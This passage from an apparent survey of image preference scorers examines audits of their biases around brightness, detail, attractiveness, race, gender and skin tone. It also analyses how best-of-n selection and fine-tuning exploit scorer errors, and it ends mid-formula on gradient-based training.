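### HPSv2 and PickScore in inpainting

Two related studies of inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of a picture, report that HPSv2 and PickScore reward opposite qualities. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), by Shen, Yuan and colleagues (a different Shen from the SRPO paper's), used two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Each generator filled every masked picture 16 times from different starting noise. The study paired the versions that a scorer rated highest and lowest, then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring image more likely relative to the lower-scoring one.

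From sample results, they concluded that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, complex, detailed compositions and vivid colours. PickScore seemed to favour dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. In the follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), Yuan, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 and then Qwen3-VL rate the results for brightness, composition and colour. The table gives GPT-4's ratings, then how far HPSv2's generator led PickScore's under each judge. The researchers interpret higher ratings as brighter, more complex and more vivid.

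| Generator and quality | Trained with HPSv2 | Trained with PickScore | Lead, GPT-4 | Lead, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet, brightness | 79.2 | 73.5 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| BrushNet, composition | 83.0 | 75.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| BrushNet, colour | 81.3 | 70.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, brightness | 76.6 | 76.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, composition | 74.5 | 73.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, colour | 71.0 | 69.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

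Both judges put HPSv2 ahead in all six rows, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the generator. By GPT-4's ratings, the lead is about eight to twelve times larger with BrushNet than with FLUX.1 Fill, where it is so small that it may not be visible.

One reason may be that training changed FLUX.1 Fill less than BrushNet. In an earlier experiment with the same basic settings for every scorer, training on HPSv2's choices raised the HPSv2 score on the main benchmark by 0.31 for BrushNet and 0.13 for FLUX.1 Fill. Learning rates may also have contributed. The tuned rate for HPSv2 was 100 times PickScore's with BrushNet but only 10 times with FLUX.1 Fill. If the models in the table used those tuned rates, part of the lead reflects how strongly each scorer's choices changed the generator.

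The figures also lack a comparison with the untrained generators. They show that training with PickScore gave dimmer and plainer pictures than training with HPSv2, but it is less clear that PickScore gives higher scores to such pictures. Training with a scorer unaffected by brightness would also give dimmer pictures than training with one that rewards it.

Yuan and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training dataset and had GPT-4 rate the chosen and rejected images. In HPDv2, used to train HPSv2, the chosen images scored higher by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, used to train PickScore, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. The researchers consider this a natural explanation for the two scorers' opposite preferences. It does explain HPSv2's, although HPDv2 also contains images from generators of very unequal quality, so the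 better images may have won for other reasons. But training on pairs with almost no difference in brightness should leave PickScore indifferent to brightness rather than make it prefer dimmer images.

Still, the two scorers conflict when used to train BrushNet. In the experiment with equal settings, training on PickScore's choices lowered BrushNet's HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32. With FLUX.1 Fill, training on either scorer's choices raised both scores, and HPSv2's choices raised the PickScore score slightly more than PickScore's own did.

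Which scorer gave the better pictures also depended on the generator. GPT-4's overall quality rating of BrushNet rose from 79.4 to 82.7 with PickScore but only to 79.9 with HPSv2. For FLUX.1 Fill, it rose from 83.9 to 84.2 with PickScore and to 84.7 with HPSv2. The researchers suggest that BrushNet's pictures are already vivid and HPSv2 makes them garish, while FLUX.1 Fill's are plain enough to benefit. This is plausible for BrushNet, but the difference for FLUX.1 Fill is too small to support much of a conclusion.

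### Smooth pictures and detailed pictures

Other researchers say that scorers favour smooth pictures with little detail, which seems to contradict HPSv2's behaviour in inpainting. Ba and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They approximate CLIP's similarity between an image v and a text t as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

where I(v; t) is the information that image and text share, and I(v) and I(t) are the amounts each contains. Suppose the text contains 4 units, all of them also in the image, and the image contains 9. The similarity is 4/√36, or 0.67. If the generator adds background and texture until the image contains 16 units, it falls to 4/√64, or 0.50, although the picture still shows everything the prompt requested.

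This is more an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP computes an angle between embeddings and does not measure information. Extra texture does not lower the score if it leaves the embedding unchanged. Preference training can also reward detail through the part of the score that does not depend on the prompt.

Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts and had a language model enrich them with matching details and stylistic phrases. Six generators made pictures from both versions. The pictures from the enriched prompts scored lower on CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore with every generator, but 0.20 to 0.41 points higher on the LAION predictor.

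The drops for HPSv2 and PickScore were tiny. Most were 0.1 points or less, and the largest was about 0.3, on the scale where CLIP's constant is 100. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.3-point drop corresponds to a 57% chance of preferring the plainer picture. It is also somewhat reasonable for a preference scorer to give a lower score to a picture with a lot in it that the user didn't request.

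A second test by the same researchers counts against a strong version of their claim. They compared detailed pictures by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with older pictures that Pick-a-Pic users had chosen. PickScore scored the detailed picture higher in 75.4% of pairs, HPSv2 in 71.6%, ImageReward in 58.0% and CLIP in 52.8%. The newer generator's better quality probably explains much of this, so any penalty for detail is small enough for other improvements to outweigh it. The researchers assumed that the detailed picture was better in every pair, so the test doesn't show how often people would agree.

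Krea AI, which worked with Black Forest Labs on the image generator FLUX.1 Krea (2025), made a similar complaint. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents the model as a way to avoid the "oversaturated 'AI look'". Krea's team found the LAION predictor "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures", as quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025). *FLUX 1 Krea*, a summary of the team's findings, adds bright images to the list. The observation about women agrees with Taylor and colleagues' caption analysis, and blurred backgrounds are common in portrait photography.

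Krea also criticises the data behind preference scorers. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team found that public preference datasets often introduced symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions. The company's later report, Perez's *Krea 2 Technical Report*, says that many image systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics. Krea sells an alternative to that look, so it has an interest in criticising it.

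Part of the conflict may come from using "detail" for two different things. In inpainting, HPSv2's "detail" was a busy composition, such as more objects and ornament, which survives resizing to CLIP's input size much better than fine surface texture does. CLIP-based scorers such as HPSv2 can therefore reward a crowded scene while barely detecting surface texture. A generator trained on such a score can lose texture without any penalty, so its smooth images may reflect the scorer's insensitivity to texture rather than a preference for smoothness.

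Low resolution can't be the whole explanation. HPSv3 receives about four times as many pixels, yet in Guo and colleagues' tests it scored clean pictures far above photographs with the grain and other flaws of analogue film, so there it evidently detected the difference and favoured the clean version.

Findings about PickScore are harder to reconcile. In inpainting, it was associated with simple compositions, and Shen and colleagues, the SRPO team, say it favours smooth images. For each of 200 prompts, they showed annotators three images, from versions of a generator trained with PickScore on early, late or all denoising steps. The annotators marked the worst image for being too smooth, too saturated or short of detail, and they most often marked the one from the version trained only on late steps. Since one mark covered all three faults, the test doesn't isolate smoothness. Ba and colleagues,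 by contrast, found that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with PickScore added detail to its images but distorted their colours. The two groups used different generators and training methods, and both judged detail by eye.

### Shared and separate tastes

Training a generator on one scorer and then scoring its images with the others gives a rough idea of how much the scorers have in common. Ba and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The HPSv2 column uses the 0–100 scale.

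| Trained on | LAION predictor | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 6.56 | 0.96 | 27.7 | 22.03 |
| HPSv2 | 6.59 | 1.07 | 28.2 | 22.00 |
| PickScore | 6.92 | 1.11 | 27.7 | 22.72 |
| ImageReward | 6.57 | 1.06 | 27.9 | 22.02 |

Optimising the generator for any of the three preference scorers also raised its LAION predictor score, although only PickScore raised it by much. All three raised the ImageReward score, and PickScore raised it more than ImageReward itself did. However, optimising for HPSv2 or PickScore hardly changed the other's score. This pattern is consistent with the scorers all rewarding general polish but differing in which colours and lighting they score highly.

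The inpainting studies suggest that scorers share some errors, so agreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that the pictures improved. As the researchers gave HPSv2 more candidates to choose from, or trained for longer on its choices, scores from the LAION predictor, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all rose, while GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. GPT-4 is not a perfect judge, but it agreed with volunteers on 86% of 500 pairs, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore.

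The evidence for biases specific to each scorer is uneven. The finding that the LAION predictor scores scenery and people highly is based on hundreds of thousands of images, and both HPSv2's outputs and its training data support the finding that it scores bright, vivid pictures highly. PickScore has a measurable separate effect on colour, but the claim that it favours purple is not well tested, and its supposed bias towards dim, plain pictures may only be the absence of HPSv2's bias towards bright, vivid ones. The claim that ImageReward favours overexposed pictures has the least support.

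## How faces, bodies and skin tone change the score

Captions that mention women are unusually common among the LAION predictor's high-scoring images, but the lighting and poses in those images could also explain the scores. Three audits from 2026 tested the effect of people's appearance more directly, looking at attractiveness, race and gender, and skin lightness.

Tests of face-analysis software can also mistake the effect of one attribute for that of another. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of testing programs that classify gender. On photographs of members of parliament, error rates seemed to depend on gender and skin colour. On generated faces that differed only in chosen attributes, they depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Hair length and skin colour were correlated in the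 photographs, where almost no light-skinned women had short hair, so errors caused by hair length could appear to be caused by skin colour.

### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a well-made picture, and whether scorers trained on people's choices make the same mistake. Forty-seven people each ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by image quality or by aesthetic preference. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Afterwards the participants rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

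The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain a generator's mistakes. On average, people rated the photograph they had ranked higher as more attractive. This held under both the quality instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006), and the effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation but don't measure the size of the effect. Another weakness is that people ranked the photographs before rating attractiveness, so ranking a face higher may have led them to rate it as more attractive.

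In a simulated leaderboard that matched attractive generated faces (average rating 67.9) against less attractive real ones (34.1), the generated faces led by 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, 63.5 to 53.7, they led by only 12 points. The smaller gap in attractiveness explains part of that difference, and real leaderboards don't select faces this way.

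To test the scorers, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 of the celebrity portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that converts a face into a list of numbers and converts an edited list back into a face. For each portrait, they changed each of 40 labelled attributes by four random amounts, which gave 16,000 images. They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows the correlation between the strength of the edits and the scores.

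| Scorer | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | attractive, tied with pointy nose | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION predictor | blond hair (0.37) | between −0.31 and 0.31 |
| CLIP | heavy makeup (−0.33) | between −0.27 and 0.27 |

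PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which doesn't show the pattern, so the correlation probably comes from training on human choices. It is less clear what the "attractive" edit changes. PickScore's next strongest correlations were with youth (0.56) and an oval face (0.55), and HPSv2.1 gave lower scores to faces edited to look chubbier (−0.58). The "attractive" edit may well change several of these traits at once, and the researchers acknowledge that it could also make the picture cleaner.

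HPSv3, whose training data includes real photographs, tended to give higher scores to more attractive people in two collections of unedited portraits. The correlation between its scores and the attractiveness labels was 0.35 in both, which means that attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Editing flaws can't explain the correlation because the portraits were unedited, but photographs of attractive people may also have better lighting or more makeup.

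Mannering and colleagues repeated the editing test with an empty caption, a caption naming the edited attribute, and a language model's detailed description of each image. The detailed descriptions tended to weaken the correlation between score and attractiveness, and for ImageReward they removed it. For the other four preference scorers, the correlation persisted with every type of caption, as we would expect if attractiveness mostly affected the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt.

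ImageReward's annotation instructions stressed fidelity over personal taste, which may be why its scores depend less on attractiveness. ImageReward also uses a different backbone from the other scorers, which could also explain the difference.

### Noise optimization as a probe

These correlations don't show what happens when someone raises the score on purpose. Two of the audits tested this with reward-based noise optimization, which *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a way to improve a single picture without retraining the generator.

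It uses a generator G that turns starting noise ε and a prompt p into an image in one step. A scorer R rates the image. Software then calculates how each number in the noise would have to change to raise the score, and moves the noise slightly in that direction:

ε ← ε + η ∇[λ R(G(ε, p), p) + K(ε)]

Here η is the step size and λ the weight of the score. The generator and the prompt stay fixed. The last term keeps the noise close to a normal length:

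K(ε) = (d − 1) log ‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖² / 2

where d is how many numbers the noise contains. K is highest when ‖ε‖ = √(d − 1), about the length of ordinary random noise. Without it, the search could move to noise unlike any that the generator had in training and produce broken images.

Eyring and colleagues wanted better pictures and knew that a single score is easier to game, so they combined four scores and stopped after 50 steps. For one generator, SD-Turbo, human raters preferred the resulting images to its ordinary ones 77% of the time. The audits instead raised one score at a time. If the same change then appears across thousands of images, the score probably rewards that change or something that comes with it.

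Mannering and colleagues ran 20 optimization steps with HPSv2.1 on 5,000 images per generator, all with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a neural network trained on human labels. The generator PixArt-α followed the prompt at first, but the average attractiveness of its faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after optimization. SDXL-Turbo's average rose from 0.49 to 0.69, and SD-Turbo's faces also became more attractive.

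HPSv2.1 received the prompt throughout, yet its average score for PixArt-α's pictures rose from 28.4 to 34.8 on the 0–100 scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 6.4-point gap means a 99.8% chance that a person who asked for an unattractive face would prefer the later picture. Other improvements may account for some of the gain. The attractiveness network is also imperfect (it matched 81% of the labels on a set of celebrity photographs), but such errors can't easily explain a change from 0.15 to 0.87.

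A smaller run used 100 images for each of three prompts, which asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. Attractiveness rose for all three prompts. According to a classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Training two generators, one on HPSv2.1 and one on PickScore, had similar effects.

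### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct finished scores. If S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

With β₀ = −1, for example, a face rated 0.9 for attractiveness loses 0.9 points and one rated 0.2 loses 0.2. β₁ shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't affect their order. The researchers chose both values to keep Ŝ close to S while reducing the mutual information between Ŝ and A, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

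The correction was fitted on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested on another 9,000 from each. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, it reduced the correlation between HPSv3 score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and the five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

Correcting the score for attractiveness takes few resources and needs no new human choices. It makes the score less dependent on attractiveness, but not necessarily more accurate. If a generator's attractive faces also have fewer flaws, the correction removes points they deserve. Errors in the attractiveness network also lead to wrong adjustments.

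### Sexualized images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used noise optimization to test whether raising a picture's score changes who appears in it and how it presents women and men. They ran 100 steps with one scorer at a time on three generators.

For the first question, the researchers used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", combining two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday activities. A classifier sorted the images into four levels of sexual content, and they counted every image above the lowest level. They also measured exposed skin as a share of the visible person, excluding the face.

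Optimizing with PickScore had the largest effect. On average, it raised the share of images flagged as sexualized by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PixArt-α with PickScore had the largest increase of any combination, 25 points.

The classifier might flag a woman more readily than a man in the same clothes. Comparing each image with its own earlier version removes this bias if it is constant, but not if the classifier is more sensitive to bare skin on women. The skin measurement doesn't depend on which images the classifier labels as sexual, and it also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so the difference is probably real.

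PickScore's training data is a plausible cause of this behaviour. It records what Pick-a-Pic's users personally liked, and earlier research that Abdel Magid and colleagues cite found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Nobody has yet shown that the dataset's sexual images are responsible, for example by retraining the scorer without them.

### Changes of race and gender

For the second question, the researchers needed images of people from different groups, generated from prompts that didn't mention race or gender. Generators rarely produce a varied set from a prompt such as "photo of a doctor". So the researchers first searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor, using pictures from another generator as a guide. They then raised the score from that starting point, with a prompt that still mentioned only a doctor.

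With ImageReward and HPSv2 (which the paper calls HPS), more than 80% of the images of Black people ended up classified as white. Among all images of non-white people, the share was 89.2% for HPSv2, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images of white people were nearly always still classified as white. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the images of women also ended up classified as men.

Whether the optimization raises or lowers the score affects how the people in the images are classified. When the researchers ran it in reverse, to lower the score, people who weren't white mostly kept their original classification, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward more images of other people became classified as Black. This was close to a test of whether almost any disturbance could bring back the generator's default, which for a doctor may be a white man. That could happen if noise found by a long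 search is fragile. The generator's defaults may still have made the change easier in one direction than in the other.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers classified race. They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, where people had stated their own race and gender, and averaged the CLIP embeddings for each of eight groups. They then labelled each generated image with the group whose average embedding was most similar to its own. An embedding also reflects lighting and style, so an image could move towards the white group's average without a matching change in the person's apparent race. The published examples show visible changes of race, but they can't confirm the exact percentages.

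The figures also do not rank the scorers reliably, because each scorer had a different weight λ. The weight was 5 for HPSv2, 1 for ImageReward, 0.05 for PickScore and 0.01 for CLIP. Some adjustment was necessary because the scores have different scales, but some of the difference between HPSv2 and CLIP may come from how strongly each one moved the noise.

### Matched sets of images

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested the scores without optimization, using sets of generated pictures that differ mainly in the race and gender of the person. One set came from *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023), which started with 100 random faces and produced six versions of each, showing men and women who look white, Black or East Asian. A human annotator had kept only starting faces whose versions looked realistic and fitted the intended groups. *SocialCounterfactuals*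 (2023) used captions that differ only in the social attributes, with a generator set to keep the rest of the picture the same. A third set, PAIRS, shows people in various jobs and surroundings.

For each scorer, collection and prompt, the researchers fitted a regression:

s = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

If the scores didn't depend on who is in the picture, β₁, β₂ and β₃ would be close to zero. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps named an occupation. Men tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and women for jobs that mostly women hold. The exceptions all favored men, who also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs. The gaps were smaller in *SocialCounterfactuals*, where uniforms and backgrounds also indicate the job.

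The ranking by race depended less on the prompt. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt asked for a "dishonest" person, which suggests that the bias affects the prompt-free term. VQAScore, however, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image shows what the text describes, ranked white people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones, so its bias affects the match between person and prompt.

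A ranking doesn't measure the size of a gap, and a tiny but consistent advantage is enough for first place. Abdel Magid and colleagues also point out that earrings, facial hair or background details sometimes change along with race or gender in the matched images.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found a different pattern for race. It used FLUX to generate 100 images per prompt, showing people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday activities. HPSv2.0, the original release, scored white people lowest, although the differences were small. It scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women slightly higher. The two studies may have used different releases of HPSv2. Their images also came from different generators, which may render some groups better than others.

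### Lightening and darkening one photograph

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026; not the Xu who led the ImageReward paper) compared versions of the same image that differed only in skin lightness. Xu used software to find the skin and made it lighter or darker by up to 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale, in steps of five. The test covered 210 real faces from FairFace, a collection of photographs with race labels, and 54 images of people generated by SDXL. The preference scorers received only the prompt "a photo".

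For each change d, Xu compared the score with that of the unaltered image:

Δ(d) = s(altered by d) − s(original)

Two numbers summarize the results. The asymmetry is positive if lightening helps the score more than darkening and negative if darkening helps more. The fidelity index is positive if the changes lower the score on average, regardless of direction.

| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated | Asymmetry, real | Fidelity index, generated | Fidelity index, real |
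|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.211 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.074 |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | +0.256 | +0.088 |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.019 | +0.012 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | +0.0013 | −0.0008 |

The LAION predictor appeared to score darker skin higher on the generated images. On real photographs, both darkening and lightening the skin lowered the score. Darkening lowered it more, but the difference was less than a sixth as large as on the generated images. Xu also picked the highest-scoring of four candidates and compared its skin tone with that of a random pick. Among the generated images, the highest-scoring one was darker by 26.1° on a standard scale of skin tone, roughly one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Among the real faces, the difference was 0.2° and not significant.

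Xu attributes the result for generated faces to differences in SDXL's lighting and composition across skin tones. This doesn't quite explain the −0.211, because each image was compared only with altered copies of itself. Perhaps SDXL lights skin too brightly, so darkening it improves the picture. The 54 images also come from only three scenes and three random seeds, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

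The drop in score on real faces might mean that the LAION predictor penalizes unusual skin, or that it penalizes any altered photograph. To find out, Xu applied the same lightness changes to everything except the skin. For the LAION predictor, the penalty was 0.81 times as large as the penalty for changing the skin, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 1.19. For PickScore, it was 1.22 times as large, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.62. Both intervals include 1, so the penalty doesn't seem to be specific to skin.

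Both versions of the test create a mismatch between the person and the surroundings, which could explain the lower score. Xu's other controls altered the whole picture. Rotating all the colours also lowered both scores, so a mismatch can't fully explain the drop. Blurring lowered the LAION predictor's score about six times as much as changing the skin did, but it raised PickScore's. "Fidelity preference" therefore describes the LAION predictor fairly well on these tests, but PickScore only partly. The control concerns the overall penalty, so it doesn't show whether the small remaining advantage for lighter skin (+0.032) is specific to skin.

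HPSv2 is probably more sensitive to these changes than Xu concludes. Xu calls it "practically insensitive" because its numbers are so small, but software often reports HPSv2 as a plain cosine of around 0.3, while PickScore's usual values are around 20. If Xu used those scales, as the size of the figures suggests, HPSv2's results need multiplying by 100 for a fair comparison. Its asymmetry on real faces would then be about +0.22, a much stronger tendency towards lighter skin than PickScore's −0.008. This would explain why choosing the best of four by HPSv2 gave skin 4.3° lighter than a random choice, a significant difference.

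HPSv2 was also the only scorer whose response clearly varied between FairFace's seven groups after correction for multiple tests. Lightening helped white and Middle Eastern faces more than darkening did, and the opposite was true for Black faces. With 30 faces per group, the test could easily have missed differences in the other scorers.

### Body shape

The same approach fails for bodies, because changing a torso's width means warping the image. Xu used SDXL to generate a separate set of 54 images of people with six different builds, then stretched and squeezed their torsos by up to 20%. Scores from the LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward were highest for the unaltered body and fell as the torso got wider or narrower. But the scores followed the amount of distortion (a correlation of −0.40) and had almost no relation to the measured width of the body (0.004). Without that comparison,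 the pattern could be mistaken for a preference for average builds.

A small trial used unstretched photographs of 62 athletes. Scores from the LAION predictor and HPSv2 varied with body shape, but the relationship was no longer significant after Xu controlled for height, sex and sport. Weightlifters, for example, differ from other athletes in their clothes and surroundings as well as their build. The evidence on body shape is therefore much weaker than the evidence on faces, and it neither establishes nor rules out a bias.

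### Comparing images and editing one image

When an auditor compares two images, the difference in score is

s₁ − s₂ = effect of the attribute + effect of everything else that differs

Averaging doesn't remove a difference that always favours one group, such as softer light, and the same is true of comparisons between generators. Editing a single photograph keeps almost everything else the same, but it adds the effect of the edit itself, which is why Xu's control on non-skin regions matters. The diffusion autoencoder falls between the two approaches because it starts from one portrait but redraws the whole face.

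| Method | What it can test | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Different real photographs | any labelled attribute | lighting, makeup, setting |
| Matched generated images | race and gender as a viewer would see them | how the generator draws each group |
| Noise optimization | what appears when the score rises | the generator's defaults, classifier errors |
| Lightness changes in one photograph | response to lighter or darker skin | damage from the edit |

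Xu's results are compatible with those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, because a change in lightness doesn't change a person's apparent race, which also depends on features such as hair and the shape of the face. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered skin tone as a measure but rejected it, partly because it varied so much with the lighting in generated images. Xu's test with generated faces suggests that they were right to be cautious.

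There is also a mathematical reason why both can be right. Suppose a scorer takes half a point off every picture of a Black person. The original photograph and its altered copies all lose the same amount, so the penalty cancels in Δ(d). Xu's method would miss this bias, but comparing matched images of different people could detect it. So a flat or symmetrical curve for skin lightness is not evidence that a scorer treats racial groups equally.

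The large effects of noise optimization could come from small differences in score. Optimization follows the direction in which the score rises, even if each step gains little, so after 100 steps a slight but consistent advantage for white faces could change most of the people in the pictures. The figure of more than 80% shows how consistently optimization pushed the images in one direction, but HPSv2 might still give two otherwise equal portraits nearly the same score.

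The audits also differ on gender. On prompts about occupations, ImageReward often turned women into men, and men often scored higher in the matched images. On portrait prompts, HPSv2.1 more often turned men into women. A developer who checked only one scorer with one kind of prompt could misjudge which gender these scores favour.

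## How selection and training exploit a scorer's errors

The audits raised scores one picture at a time to find out what a scorer rewards. Developers also raise scores in ordinary work, through best-of-n selection and training. Keeping the highest-scoring of a few dozen pictures usually helps, even with a mediocre scorer. Training can raise scores much further, and in several experiments the score kept rising while the pictures got worse.

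### What best-of-n selection gains

Suppose a generator makes n images for one prompt. As before, an image's score is the sum of its quality q and the scorer's error, or bias, b:

s = q + b

If q and b are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_q² and σ_b², the variance of the score is σ_s² = σ_q² + σ_b².

On average, the highest of n scores lies m_n standard deviations above the mean, where m_n is 1.03 for n = 4 and 2.34 for n = 64. Selection therefore raises the score by m_n σ_s. With normal distributions, an image that scores d points above average is on average d × σ_q²/σ_s² better than average. Combining the two gives

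gain in quality = m_n σ_q² / σ_s

gain in bias = m_n σ_b² / σ_s

For every n, bias accounts for σ_b²/σ_s² of the total gain, which is also its share of the score's variance. The table gives the gains in standard deviations of quality.

| Bias's share of the variance | Quality, n = 4 | Bias, n = 4 | Quality, n = 64 | Bias, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.23 | 2.10 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
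| 80% | 0.46 | 1.84 | 1.05 | 4.19 |

In the last row, choosing the best of 64 pictures raises the score by 5.2 units, but only about one of those units is quality, so anyone who took the score at face value would overestimate the improvement about fivefold. The chosen picture would still be clearly better than an ordinary one. Under these assumptions, more bias makes selection less useful but never harmful.

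In 2023, Xu and colleagues selected the highest-scoring of 64 images for each prompt and had people compare it with the ordinary output of Stable Diffusion v1.4. People preferred the selected image in 67.2% of comparisons with HPS as the scorer, 72.2% with PickScore and 73.3% with ImageReward.

The normal model predicts a slightly better result for ImageReward. If ρ is the correlation between a score and one person's opinion, the score should predict that person's choice between two images with probability

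1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of 0.46, at which the highest-scoring of 64 images should beat an ordinary image about 79% of the time. The observed rate is lower, perhaps because the score is less reliable among the highest-scoring images. But the shortfall is weak evidence of this, because the accuracy figure comes from a different test, with annotators chosen for their agreement with the researchers.

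### When selection makes pictures worse

Quality and bias may not be independent. In general, the gain in quality is

m_n (σ_q² + Cov(q, b)) / σ_s

where Cov(q, b) is negative if the scorer tends to overrate worse images. Selection lowers quality once this covariance is below −σ_q².

In a test by Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), selecting images by one score lowered others. The test, reported in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, used Infinity, a generator that builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. For each of 200 prompts, the researchers generated 390 images and kept the one that a given scorer rated highest.

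| Image chosen by | LAION predictor | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no selection | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| LAION predictor | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIP | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |

Choosing pictures by the LAION predictor lowered both scores that use the prompt, while choosing by ImageReward lowered neither of the other two scores. The harm was small. A drop of 0.07 in ImageReward corresponds to a 48% chance that a person would prefer the chosen picture to an ordinary one. Riise and colleagues did not ask people to compare the pictures.

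The normal model fits these results well. If images from the same prompt have LAION scores with a standard deviation of 0.38, choosing the best of 54, 195 and 390 should add 0.87, 1.04 and 1.12 points. The actual gains were 0.86, 1.02 and 1.13. Making about seven times as many images, 390 instead of 54, added only about a quarter of a point.

*Flash-BoN* (2026) found an even flatter curve. With the generator Wan 2.1, the best ImageReward score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch of candidates, then hardly changed for the rest of a five-minute search. Images selected with ImageReward tended towards one narrow style whatever the prompt, while those selected with other scorers were more varied. Selection can evidently reduce variety even when it has almost stopped raising the score.

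Quality can also fall when people like a feature in moderation but the scorer rewards it without limit. Let x be the strength of a picture's colour, measured in standard deviations from the generator's average. Suppose that the score is simply x, while people's liking is

q = x − x²/4

People like x = 2 best, and x = 4 is no better than x = 0. The best of 64 pictures typically has an x of about 2.3, which is close to ideal. Only one picture in about 31,600 has an x above 4, so best-of-n would need an n in the tens of thousands to regularly pick pictures that people like no better than those at x = 0.

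Rare images unlike the scorer's training data can cause trouble sooner. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a fault that was absent from the training data and raises its score enough to win any comparison. The chance that a faulty image wins is 0.4% among n = 4 images, 6% among 64 and 63% among 1,000. As n grows, the typical result improves until n is large enough that faulty images usually win.

### From selection to training

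Best-of-n can only choose among pictures that the generator already makes. Training can change the generator until its average picture has x = 4.

A simple way to do this is to generate many images, fine-tune the generator on the highest-scoring ones, and repeat. Xu and colleagues tried this method, RAFT, with ImageReward. On prompts from real users, people preferred the trained generator to the original in 49.9% of comparisons after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

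Errors in ImageReward may not be the only cause. Even without such errors, a generator trained repeatedly on its own output can deteriorate, and the experiment did not include a comparison generator retrained on randomly chosen images. Xu and colleagues also point out that even a generator's best images may be poor when the prompts are difficult.

More direct methods fall into two groups, depending on what they take from the scorer. Gradient-based methods use the fact that a scorer is a differentiable function. Software can compute how a small change in each pixel would alter the score, then use the chain rule to work back from the pixels to the generator's weights θ:

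∇_θ s = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_x s

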